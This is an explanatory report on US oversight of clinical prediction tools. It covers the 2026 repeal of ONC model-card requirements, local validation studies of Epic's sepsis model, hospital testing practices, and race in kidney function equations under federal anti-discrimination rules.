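| Details and output | Developed and funded by the record vendor. The output is a prediction: the probability of an unplanned return to one of four partner hospitals within 30 days of discharge. |
| Purpose | Helps nurses and case managers choose which adult medical patients to call. Informs their judgment and does not replace it. |
| Cautions | Do not use for children or maternity patients, or to decide whether a patient is ready to leave. The score does not count returns to other hospitals. |
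| Training data | 180,000 discharges from four city hospitals, 2018–2022, excluding patients who died or transferred. Uses age and sex but not race, ethnicity, language or the other listed traits. Median age 63; 54% women. No rural hospitals. |
| Fairness in development | The vendor compared sensitivity by age and sex, and retrained the model after finding more missed cases among patients over 80. |
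| External validation | Not available. |
| Performance | In internal test data, sensitivity is 65% and positive predictive value 30%. Sensitivity is 66% for women and 64% for men. External results and outcome studies: not available. |
| Upkeep | The vendor checks accuracy, overall and by sex, once a year. Results in local data: not available. |
| Updates | Not available. |

This card has all 11 gaps that the rule permitted, so it would have complied, but it still gives a purchasing committee a lot of useful information. A patient who falls ill again and goes to a fifth hospital counts as a success in the training data. If poorer patients move between hospitals more often, the score will tend to rate them as low-risk, the same kind of label bias that affected the cost-based score.

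The committee could also see that nobody had compared results by language, even though the tool determines who gets a phone call. A rural hospital would learn that the vendor had neither trained nor tested the score on patients like its own. The hospital would then know what to ask the vendor and what to test before switching the tool on, though these gaps do not prove that the score would fail there.

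### What the 2026 rule removes

ONC proposed the repeal in December 2025 as part of a plan to delete 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency's stated reasons for dropping the model cards were that nobody had shown they were clinically useful and that the White House wanted less regulation of AI.

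The final rule, HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026. It deletes only 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It shortens the decision support criterion, one of those seven. The certification program no longer requires vendors to display source attributes for predictive tools, keep those attributes up to date or manage the tools' risks (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

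The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the federal audit office. The old duties remain law until then.

ONC's new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), refers to "super intelligence (SI)-enabled" products where the proposal referred to AI-enabled ones, so a search for "artificial intelligence" may miss relevant passages. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that a September 2026 executive order required federal agencies to use the new term for all AI. The term therefore does not limit the rule to very advanced systems.

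Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the repeal, reports the agency's final reasons for it: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal anti-discrimination rule. Gayed adds that ONC had seen no benefit that justified the cost, and that the requirements affected a fairly small group of developers. The small number of developers supports the repeal less than it seems to, because it limited the total burden, while the benefit could still reach the many hospitals that buy from them.

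The savings estimates for HTI-5 cover the whole rule, with its 14 deleted and seven revised criteria, so they don't show what the model cards cost. Pennic reports that ONC expects the rule to save $108.1 million a year from 2027. The headline figure of about $1.55 billion is what those savings would be worth today if they continued forever, at a discount rate of 7%.

The EHR Association (2026), the software vendors' trade body, welcomed several of the changes in the final rule but did not mention model cards. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on model cards opposed removing them.

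### Who read the cards

The claim that clinicians seldom opened the cards is plausible, since a nurse answering an alert has no time to study a tool's training data. The X-ray experiments also give some reason to doubt that more information on the screen would help, since doctors who saw an explanation of bad advice still tended to follow it. Whether clinicians used the cards is a fair test of the rule, because the health department presented them in 2023 as a service to clinical users.

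Some of the commenters replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, procurement and safety. The text of HTI-1 supports them, because it required vendors to give access to "a limited set of identified users" rather than to every clinician. A vendor could therefore comply without showing a card to any bedside nurse. Gayed, by contrast, describes the card as a screen for clinicians that nobody read.

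There is also some evidence that hospitals used the attributes in this way. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* requires them in its checklist for bringing a new clinical AI tool into a hospital, and reports that the rule led several major academic medical centers to adopt the model card standard in their AI governance programs. This shows that committees asked for the cards, but not that the cards changed any purchasing decisions.

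Usage data might have settled part of the dispute, but Nonalgorithmic and Gayed both report the agency's conclusion without saying how often anyone opened a card. A simple count would be misleading anyway, because a committee may read a card once, before purchase, and its decision then affects every patient the tool scores. It would be more useful to know how often hospitals rejected a tool, restricted it or changed its threshold because of something on the card. The duty will have lasted less than two years when it ends, which is a short time to gather such evidence.

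ONC's observation about clinicians is a good reason to stop requiring a screen inside the record, but not to stop requiring disclosure. Vendors could have given buyers the same 31 facts in a document at much lower cost.

ONC's decision is harder to defend given how it handled the privacy and security criteria in the same proposal. It had also planned to remove all 13 of them, but dropped the plan after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that health care providers feared having to check for these features themselves, and that small and rural providers worried most because they have the least power to demand them in a contract. Gayed thinks it sensible to keep federal rules for security that buyers can't easily verify and let the market decide how vendors explain their AI, but a hospital can't easily verify a tool's training data either. It can probably find out whether software logs users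 out automatically more easily than it can learn which patients a developer left out of that data five years earlier.

The other federal rules ONC cites leave gaps. Device law exempts some decision support software. The anti-discrimination rule applies to the hospitals and doctors who use a tool, and they need information from its vendor to comply. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the anti-discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for many tools inside the record.

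### What a hospital now has to put in its contract

After December 28, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes for a tool outside device law will usually have to negotiate for them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write them into the purchase agreement and require them again with every model update. Vendors can keep their existing cards under HTI-5, but they will have no duty to maintain them, so a card may describe a version the hospital no longer runs. The agreement should therefore require a date and version number on each card.

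A contract can also require more than HTI-1 did. The hospital can refuse to accept "not available" as an answer on external validation. It can specify the fairness measure and the groups to compare, and ask for the number of patients behind each result. For the hypothetical readmission score, it might require sensitivity by preferred language and a count of the patients who returned to hospitals outside the vendor's data. It can also reserve the right to test the tool on its own patients and share the results with other hospitals.

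Nonalgorithmic warns that, with the risk-management duty gone, no federal rule requires the developer to keep monitoring how a predictive tool performs after launch. The reporting duties in device law still apply to the tools it covers. The contract should therefore have a separate monitoring clause that specifies who checks performance, how often, and what happens if performance falls. It should also give the hospital access to the tool's past outputs so that the hospital can compare predictions with patient outcomes.

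Nonalgorithmic illustrates the value of such records with a pilot in which AI helps decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review, so reviewers reversed about 58% of the cases the AI had not approved. A model card written before launch could not have included that reversal rate, which became known only because the government kept records and a lawsuit made them public. Approving payment is a different task from predicting illness, but such records are useful for both.

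Private contracts are a poor substitute for a common rule in other respects. A large health system can threaten to buy elsewhere, while a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. A hospital in the middle of a long contract may have no leverage until renewal. Buyers may also ask for different facts in different formats, which makes products harder to compare and could cost vendors some of the money the repeal was meant to save. Researchers and patients lose as well, because they could read the public account of a vendor's risk management but have no right to see a private contract.

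### Voluntary model cards

Hospitals can take their questions from a model card template published by the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit group of health systems and technology companies. The template covers many of the same topics as the source attributes, including a tool's intended use, limits and performance. With a shared template, small hospitals don't have to draft their own, and a vendor can complete one form for many customers.

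A voluntary card can also cover tools that HTI-1 left out, such as a model a hospital buys separately from its record system or builds itself. The hospital's own data scientists would then have to answer the same questions as an outside vendor, including whether anyone had tested the model for each patient group.

A voluntary card is weak because developers choose whether to complete it. Those with good results have the most reason to do so, and a developer that has found a large gap between groups can leave the card unpublished. Using a template also does not ensure that the entries are accurate. A hospital can refuse to buy any tool without a completed card, but to check the entries it has to test the tool on its own patients.

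## The Epic sepsis model and testing in the hospital that uses it

Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of hospital record systems, supplies a sepsis alert that hundreds of hospitals have activated. In 2021, researchers at one of these hospitals tested the model on their own patients and found it much less accurate than Epic had stated. That study and later ones show how much work local validation takes.

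### What the 2021 study found

Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it throughout the stay.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic's internal documents and earlier reports had put it between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

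Michigan Medicine set the alert to go off at a score of 6. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%. The positive predictive value (PPV) follows from these figures and the prevalence of sepsis:

**PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]**

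With a prevalence of 7%, the share of alerts that are correct is 0.0231 / (0.0231 + 0.1581), or about 13%. The more precise prevalence of 6.6% gives 12%, the figure the researchers reported. The model flagged 843 patients correctly and 6,128 falsely, or about seven false alerts for every correct one.

A correct alert is of little use if doctors are already treating the patient. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

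### Epic's reply

Epic called the analysis hypothetical because it left out the tuning that should come before a launch. The company said a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Jercich reports that Epic also argued the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

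The argument about thresholds is weak. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a higher one would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds already missed. The AUC also summarizes performance across all thresholds, so changing the threshold cannot improve it. The point about the 183 patients is better, because an early alert could have saved some of them, but it holds only if staff would still respond to alerts after so many false alarms.

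Epic and the study also defined sepsis differently. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author says that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he calls "imprecise". This is a dispute about the label, as with the cost-based risk score.

Epic denied that the model was secret, saying that its customers could see the full formula and its accuracy figures. But a hospital cannot tell from the formula how well the model will work on its own patients.

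### The redesigned model

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, before the study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it, and that it had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins.

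Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, also led the largest test of the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had first adjusted the model to their own data. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

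| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the original at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, the original had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. False alarms remain a problem, however, because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours.

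The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour (last row of the table) because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour if no blood count is available. The model could not have warned anyone about these patients. At Michigan, it caught 60% of the remaining 70% of sepsis cases, or about 42% of all cases.

According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of its sepsis model by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

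It is unclear whether either version saves lives. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, know of only one study that suggests a benefit. That study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model. But it identified patients from billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if no more patients survived.

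### Why performance varies

The model's accuracy varies with the patients a hospital treats. Wong and colleagues found the new model weaker at the two sites that consisted only of a large referral center, where patients are more complex and sepsis more often begins after admission. An earlier study of the original model at nine hospitals similarly found that it performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Accuracy also varies between departments. At Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, Dutta and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings and the sickest patients are harder to pick out.

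The definition of sepsis changes the result even when the patients and scores stay the same. Dutta and colleagues compared the model's scores for 198,494 visits with three standard definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research; the new model's training target | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
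| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A vendor could truthfully quote any of these rows. The AUC is highest under SEP-1, but Sepsis-3 yields the most correct alerts per hundred, partly because more patients meet its definition of sepsis.

Some alerts also come after treatment has begun. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the score and set off the alert. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations by restricting which scores counted.

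| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted on their own suspicions, the original model predicted sepsis slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.47. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's median warning time was zero minutes at two county emergency departments in Texas.

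The new version is better in this respect. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order because they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore still come from doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis.

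Performance can also change over time. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites a STAT analysis in which the accuracy of Epic's algorithm dropped significantly over the years. An alert can distort the data that hospitals use to check it. If it prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet a definition of sepsis based on those orders, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the launch.

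### How a hospital tests a tool

The best way to begin local validation is with a silent trial, in which the tool scores real patients but staff do not see the results. Mass General Brigham trained the new model on about 250,000 earlier visits and then ran it silently for more than five months. The researchers also read 35 patient records to confirm that their automated definitions of sepsis worked. A hospital has to run the silent trial before launch, because alerts are hard to withdraw once they are in use. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because the four health systems already depended on the alerts.

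The hospital should decide in advance what to count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new model silently at three Massachusetts hospitals, without training it on local data. Its AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every correct one, when the researchers used each patient's highest score. The AUC was only 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one, when they evaluated the scores hour by hour, as staff would experience them. The usual method makes the model look better because it uses the best moment in the hours before sepsis began, and staff can't know at the time when that moment is.

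The same trial can supply the subgroup evaluation. Tuttle and colleagues found similar sensitivity across racial groups, between 57% and 63%, but a large gap by age:

| | Under 34 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 54 | 550 |
| Sensitivity | 35% | 67% |
| PPV | 23% | 14% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

With 54 cases, the true sensitivity for the youngest group could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%, but even the top of that range is well below the figure for the oldest. The model ranks young patients better, but few of them reach a threshold that suits older people. A hospital that compared only AUCs would have missed this and concluded that the model worked better for young patients. Wong and colleagues compared groups by AUC and reported no major disparities by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that tracked how common sepsis was. Their result is reassuring about the model's ranking,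 but it is weaker evidence of which patients an alert misses.

Next, the hospital chooses a threshold for each setting. The score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across Wong and colleagues' four sites, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. In Boston, the threshold with the best balance across all visits was 9, which caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of visits. For patients admitted through the emergency department, it was 18, which caught 69% and flagged 36%. A ward can use such a threshold only if its nurses have time to answer the alerts.

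Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts, for example for eight hours, to reduce the burden on staff, but muting needs to be tested too. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated it, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct alerts.

After launch, the hospital has to keep counting total alerts, correct alerts and missed cases, and it should record how staff respond to the alerts. It also has to repeat the full test when the vendor updates the model or the laboratory changes a method. Dutta and colleagues checked accuracy every week for five months and found no decline, but that is too short a period to rule one out.

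Finally, the hospital needs a written rule for switching the alert off, agreed before launch. It should name who decides and how the ward will screen for sepsis without the alert. For example, the rule might require a review if sensitivity falls below 50% over three months, and suspension if the review confirms the fall. The review is necessary because the fall may be due to chance. With 30 sepsis cases in three months, a tool that truly catches 60% will catch fewer than half in about one period in ten. Without a rule, the decision tends to come late and informally. Doctors tuned out the original model's alerts or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*.

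### What the Joint Commission asks of hospitals

The Joint Commission is the main body that accredits US hospitals. In September 2025 it published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, the nonprofit that also offers the voluntary model card. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists ongoing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety problems among the guidance's seven elements. According to a summary in *JAMA*, *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), the two organizations ask hospitals to address bias by requesting the vendor's bias data and model cards, testing tools on local data and auditing them regularly for bias.

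Under the guidance, FDA clearance does not replace this work. The Joint Commission (2025) warns that even a validated or approved tool can disrupt clinical work and lead to errors when a hospital introduces it.

The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance is not binding, as the law firm analysis by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, notes. Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development* reports that the two organizations also want local validation and monitoring "to be flexibly interpreted" to suit each organization. That flexibility lets a small clinic use the guidance, but also makes it hard to tell when a hospital has failed to follow it.

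In June 2026 the Joint Commission added an AI certification for healthcare organizations that covers governance, data management, bias reduction, monitoring and staff training. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the program is voluntary and does not certify individual products. A certified hospital may therefore have a sound process and still use a poor sepsis model.

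The guidance and the certification are both voluntary, so a hospital's accreditation does not depend on either. Radiology is getting a separate AI accreditation program, in which the American College of Radiology will assess how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, December 2, 2026).

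### Which hospitals test their tools

Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Health Affairs*, analyzed responses from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. Of the 65% that used predictive models, 61% had tested them on their own patients' data for accuracy and only 44% for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models rather than relying on a vendor's.

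Hospitals that predicted inpatients' risks were also more likely to test their models than those that used models for billing or to choose outpatients for follow-up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The researchers suggest that hospitals may wrongly regard administrative tools as less risky. The cost-based risk score was used to choose outpatients, and its bias affected who got extra care.

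The figures in the 2024 survey were much higher, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Hospitals may have improved quickly, but part of the rise may come from a broader survey question, because the published summaries do not limit these figures to tests on a hospital's own data.

### Whether small hospitals can test

The argument for requiring every deployer to test a tool is that only the deployer can find out how it works on its own patients. An editorial published with the 2021 study argued that health systems must support data scientists who can evaluate such models, just as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients. According to Fierce Healthcare, the editorial also conceded that local validation may be impossible for complex models, which would shift more responsibility to developers.

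Small hospitals have too few patients to test the model quickly, and they also lack data scientists. The Boston study included two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, or about nine a month each. Estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points takes about 369 cases. One such hospital would need more than three years to collect them, and much longer to compare groups of patients, and the vendor might replace the model in that time.

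Nong and colleagues propose technical support, evaluation tools and educational resources for these hospitals. In *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, Olsen (2026) reports that the Joint Commission's leaders say the certification is workable for small rural clinics. These measures could help with skills and procedures, but they cannot supply the missing cases.

Hospitals can pool their test results. In Wong and colleagues' study, each health system ran the same analysis on its own data, and the researchers combined only the results, so no patient records left any site. A group of rural hospitals could do the same with a shared analyst or with test software from the vendor. The vendor has an interest in a good result, so the hospitals should choose the definition of sepsis and the measures themselves. Hospitals can also report single errors to a shared national network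 run by the patient safety organization ECRI, which began accepting reports of problems with AI in August 2026 (Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). These reports can reveal a new kind of failure, but not how often it happens.

A tool can perform well on pooled data and still fail at one hospital, so each hospital has to do some checking of its own. A small hospital could run the alert silently for a month, count how many alerts each shift would have received, and have a doctor read the records of the month's nine or so sepsis patients to see whether the tool flagged them before treatment began. If a tool really catches 80% of cases, the chance that it would catch three or fewer out of nine is about 0.3%, so even this small test could expose a failure as large as the one in Michigan. It could not detect a moderate shortfall or a gap between patient groups.

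Small hospitals therefore need partners or the vendor to provide subgroup evaluation and precise estimates, but they should still run the alert silently for a month and review records themselves. A hospital that cannot do even that cannot know whether the alert helps its patients, and should leave it off.

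## Race in kidney function estimates and US anti-discrimination law

For more than a decade, most US laboratories estimated kidney function with a formula that gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result. The formula used race as an explicit input, unlike the cost-based risk score, which disadvantaged Black patients without using race. Federal anti-discrimination law treats the two kinds of tool differently, and a rule issued in July 2026 widened the difference.

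### A multiplier of 1.159

Healthy kidneys filter waste out of the blood. Measuring the filtration rate directly takes hours, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail. In 2009 a research group called CKD-EPI published a formula fitted to patients whose filtration had been measured directly. For anyone with raised creatinine, it is:

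**eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / κ)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)**

The result, eGFR, is the estimated filtration rate in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size. The constant κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The formula is an ordinary regression, far simpler than most clinical AI, but the federal rule discussed below covers both.

CKD-EPI included the multiplier because Black participants in its data had, on average, higher creatinine than other participants with the same measured filtration. Researchers often attributed this, on weak evidence, to greater muscle mass. The formula had only two race categories, so a patient with one Black and one White parent could get either result, depending on which category someone chose.

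The multiplier mattered most near a threshold. In the United States, adults can start accumulating waiting time for a donated kidney when their eGFR falls to 20 or below, or when they begin dialysis. For a hypothetical 57-year-old woman with a creatinine of 2.8 mg/dL, the formula gives an eGFR of 18.0 if she is not Black, so she can join the list and start accumulating time. If she is Black, the formula multiplies that result by 1.159, and her eGFR of 20.9 is too high to qualify.

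A Black patient reached the threshold of 20 only when the estimate before multiplication had fallen to about 17.3 (20 / 1.159). If kidney function declines by 1.5 points a year, falling from 20 to 17.3 takes almost two years. HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), the main federal rule on discrimination in health care, describes the effect as requiring Black patients to have more advanced kidney failure before they could receive the same care.

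### The 2021 equation and the waiting list

In September 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new CKD-EPI equation without race:

**eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / κ)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)**

CKD-EPI's new formula gives the woman in the example an estimate of 19.1 whatever her race, so she qualifies. CKD-EPI removed the multiplier and refitted the formula to combined data from Black and other participants, which slightly raised the estimates for patients who are not Black.

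The new equation is not more accurate in every respect. CKD-EPI compared the versions with directly measured filtration in a separate set of patients, and the table gives the median error.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

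The typical error for Black patients is about as large as before but in the opposite direction, and the difference between the two groups has grown from 3.2 points to 7.5. An evaluator who wanted equal errors would therefore prefer the old formula. The case for the new formula depends partly on which errors do more harm. An estimate that is too high can delay a referral or a place on the transplant list, and the old formula made that error more often for the group that already had more kidney failure. An estimate that is too low can also do harm, such as by leading to an unnecessarily low drug dose or the rejection of a healthy kidney donor. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimate more accurate and narrows the difference between groups, so it is the best remedy where hospitals can get the test.

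Changing the formula did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. The national transplant network banned race-based estimates for listing in 2022 and began correcting waiting times in January 2023. Each transplant hospital had a year to find Black candidates whose old laboratory results would have qualified them earlier without the multiplier, and to ask the network to backdate their waiting time. If the woman in the example had joined the list two years late, her hospital could use her old creatinine result to restore those years. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024 the network had adjusted the waiting times of more than 14,300 Black candidates by an average of two years.

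This is one of the few cases in which an institution has identified the individual patients disadvantaged by a biased tool and restored part of what they lost. It could do so because laboratories had kept the inputs and the formula was public. A hospital that doesn't keep the inputs and outputs of a commercial risk score could not do the same.

### What 45 CFR 92.210 requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. The health department's 2024 rule applies this ban to decision tools. The provision, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, is three sentences long and usually goes by its number, 92.210:

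- Paragraph (a) prohibits discrimination on any of the six grounds through the use of these tools.
- Paragraph (b) imposes an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- Paragraph (c) requires reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool identified under (b).

The prohibition has applied since July 5, 2024, and the other two duties since May 1, 2025. All three cover any tool that supports clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to a machine learning model that acts on its own. The provision does not cover billing, scheduling or staffing software that is unrelated to decisions about patient care.

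The rule binds "covered entities", which are mainly hospitals, clinics, practitioners and insurers that receive federal money. HHS also began to count Medicare Part B, which pays for most doctors' services, as federal assistance, so few practices fall outside the rule. Selling to hospitals does not by itself make a software company a covered entity. A university hospital that builds its own model is covered if it receives federal money.

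Many commenters objected that hospitals do not know how vendors build their tools. Some wanted developers to share liability, and one wanted strict liability for developers alone. Another asked for a safe harbor for hospitals that use a tool as its developer intended. HHS rejected all three proposals and held each covered entity responsible for its own use of these tools. FDA authorization does not remove that responsibility, because bias can appear after a device enters clinical use.

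HHS also declined to require hospitals to tell patients which tools they use, citing the cost and how often the tools change. Commenters had warned that patients would then have no way of knowing whether anyone had broken the rule. This is a serious weakness because enforcement relies partly on complaints.

### How the civil rights office judges reasonable effort

The department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces the rule. It judges each case on its facts, and the 2024 rule lists factors it may consider: the covered entity's size and resources, whether the entity used the tool as intended or customized it, what the developer disclosed, and whether the entity has a process for evaluating tools. OCR's January 2025 letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, adds another factor, the information available when the tool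 was used. A large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer has to do more than a small practice.

A hospital that has reason to suspect that a tool uses a protected trait, or should know that the tool could discriminate, should consult public sources or ask the developer. It does not have to obtain the training data. HHS expected hospitals to get much of this information through the federal model card rule. Now that the rule has been repealed, hospitals are left to get the information by contract, but they still have a duty to look for it.

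For some tools, a hospital could hardly claim that it didn't know about the risk of discrimination. The 2024 rule names the race-adjusted kidney equation and repeats a list of other types of tools that may discriminate by race, including calculators for heart failure, kidney stones, breast cancer, fractures and lung function.

The simplest mitigation for the kidney equation is to switch to the 2021 version. The HHS Office for Civil Rights letter also allows a hospital to keep the old formula, provided it makes reasonable efforts to ensure that patients entered as "Black" do not get fewer referrals or transplant listings than they would if entered as "non-Black". In practice, staff would have to calculate both results and act on the lower one, which leaves little reason to keep the multiplier. For other tools, the letter suggests written policies, staff training, audits of the tools in use,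 and a way for staff to override and report doubtful outputs.

The letter explains the regulation but is not binding, and the HHS Office for Civil Rights can withdraw such documents without making a new rule. In January 2026 the office disavowed or rescinded a number of its civil rights documents and told covered entities not to rely on them. The wording of section 92.210 is therefore a safer basis for a hospital's policy than any letter about it.

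### Whether 92.210 is still in force

In October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions of the 2024 rule to the extent that they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (June 2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include section 92.210, and states that the rest of the rule remains in force. In its announcement of the notice, HHS said it would continue to enforce the protections based on race, color, national origin, age and disability, and the parts of sex discrimination law that the court had left in place.

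Hospitals therefore still have all three duties in 92.210. The dispute is now about the meaning of "discrimination" in the first.

### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, color or national origin in federally funded programs but does not define discrimination. For six decades, federal regulations under Title VI covered both disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race, and disparate impact, in which a neutral practice unintentionally harms one race more than others.

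On July 23, 2026, HHS announced a rule that immediately removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, lists three of the deleted provisions. The first prohibited criteria and methods that have a discriminatory effect. The second required a recipient that had discriminated in the past to take affirmative action to overcome the results. The third allowed recipients to give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately.

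HHS argues that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and that its old regulations went further than the statute. It also says the threat of liability for unequal results encouraged hospitals and universities to balance outcomes by race. The rule follows an April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability and a similar rule that the Department of Justice (2025) issued that December. According to LeadingAge, the office said it would have acted even without the order, because disparate-impact liability raises constitutional concerns and makes compliance confusing and costly.

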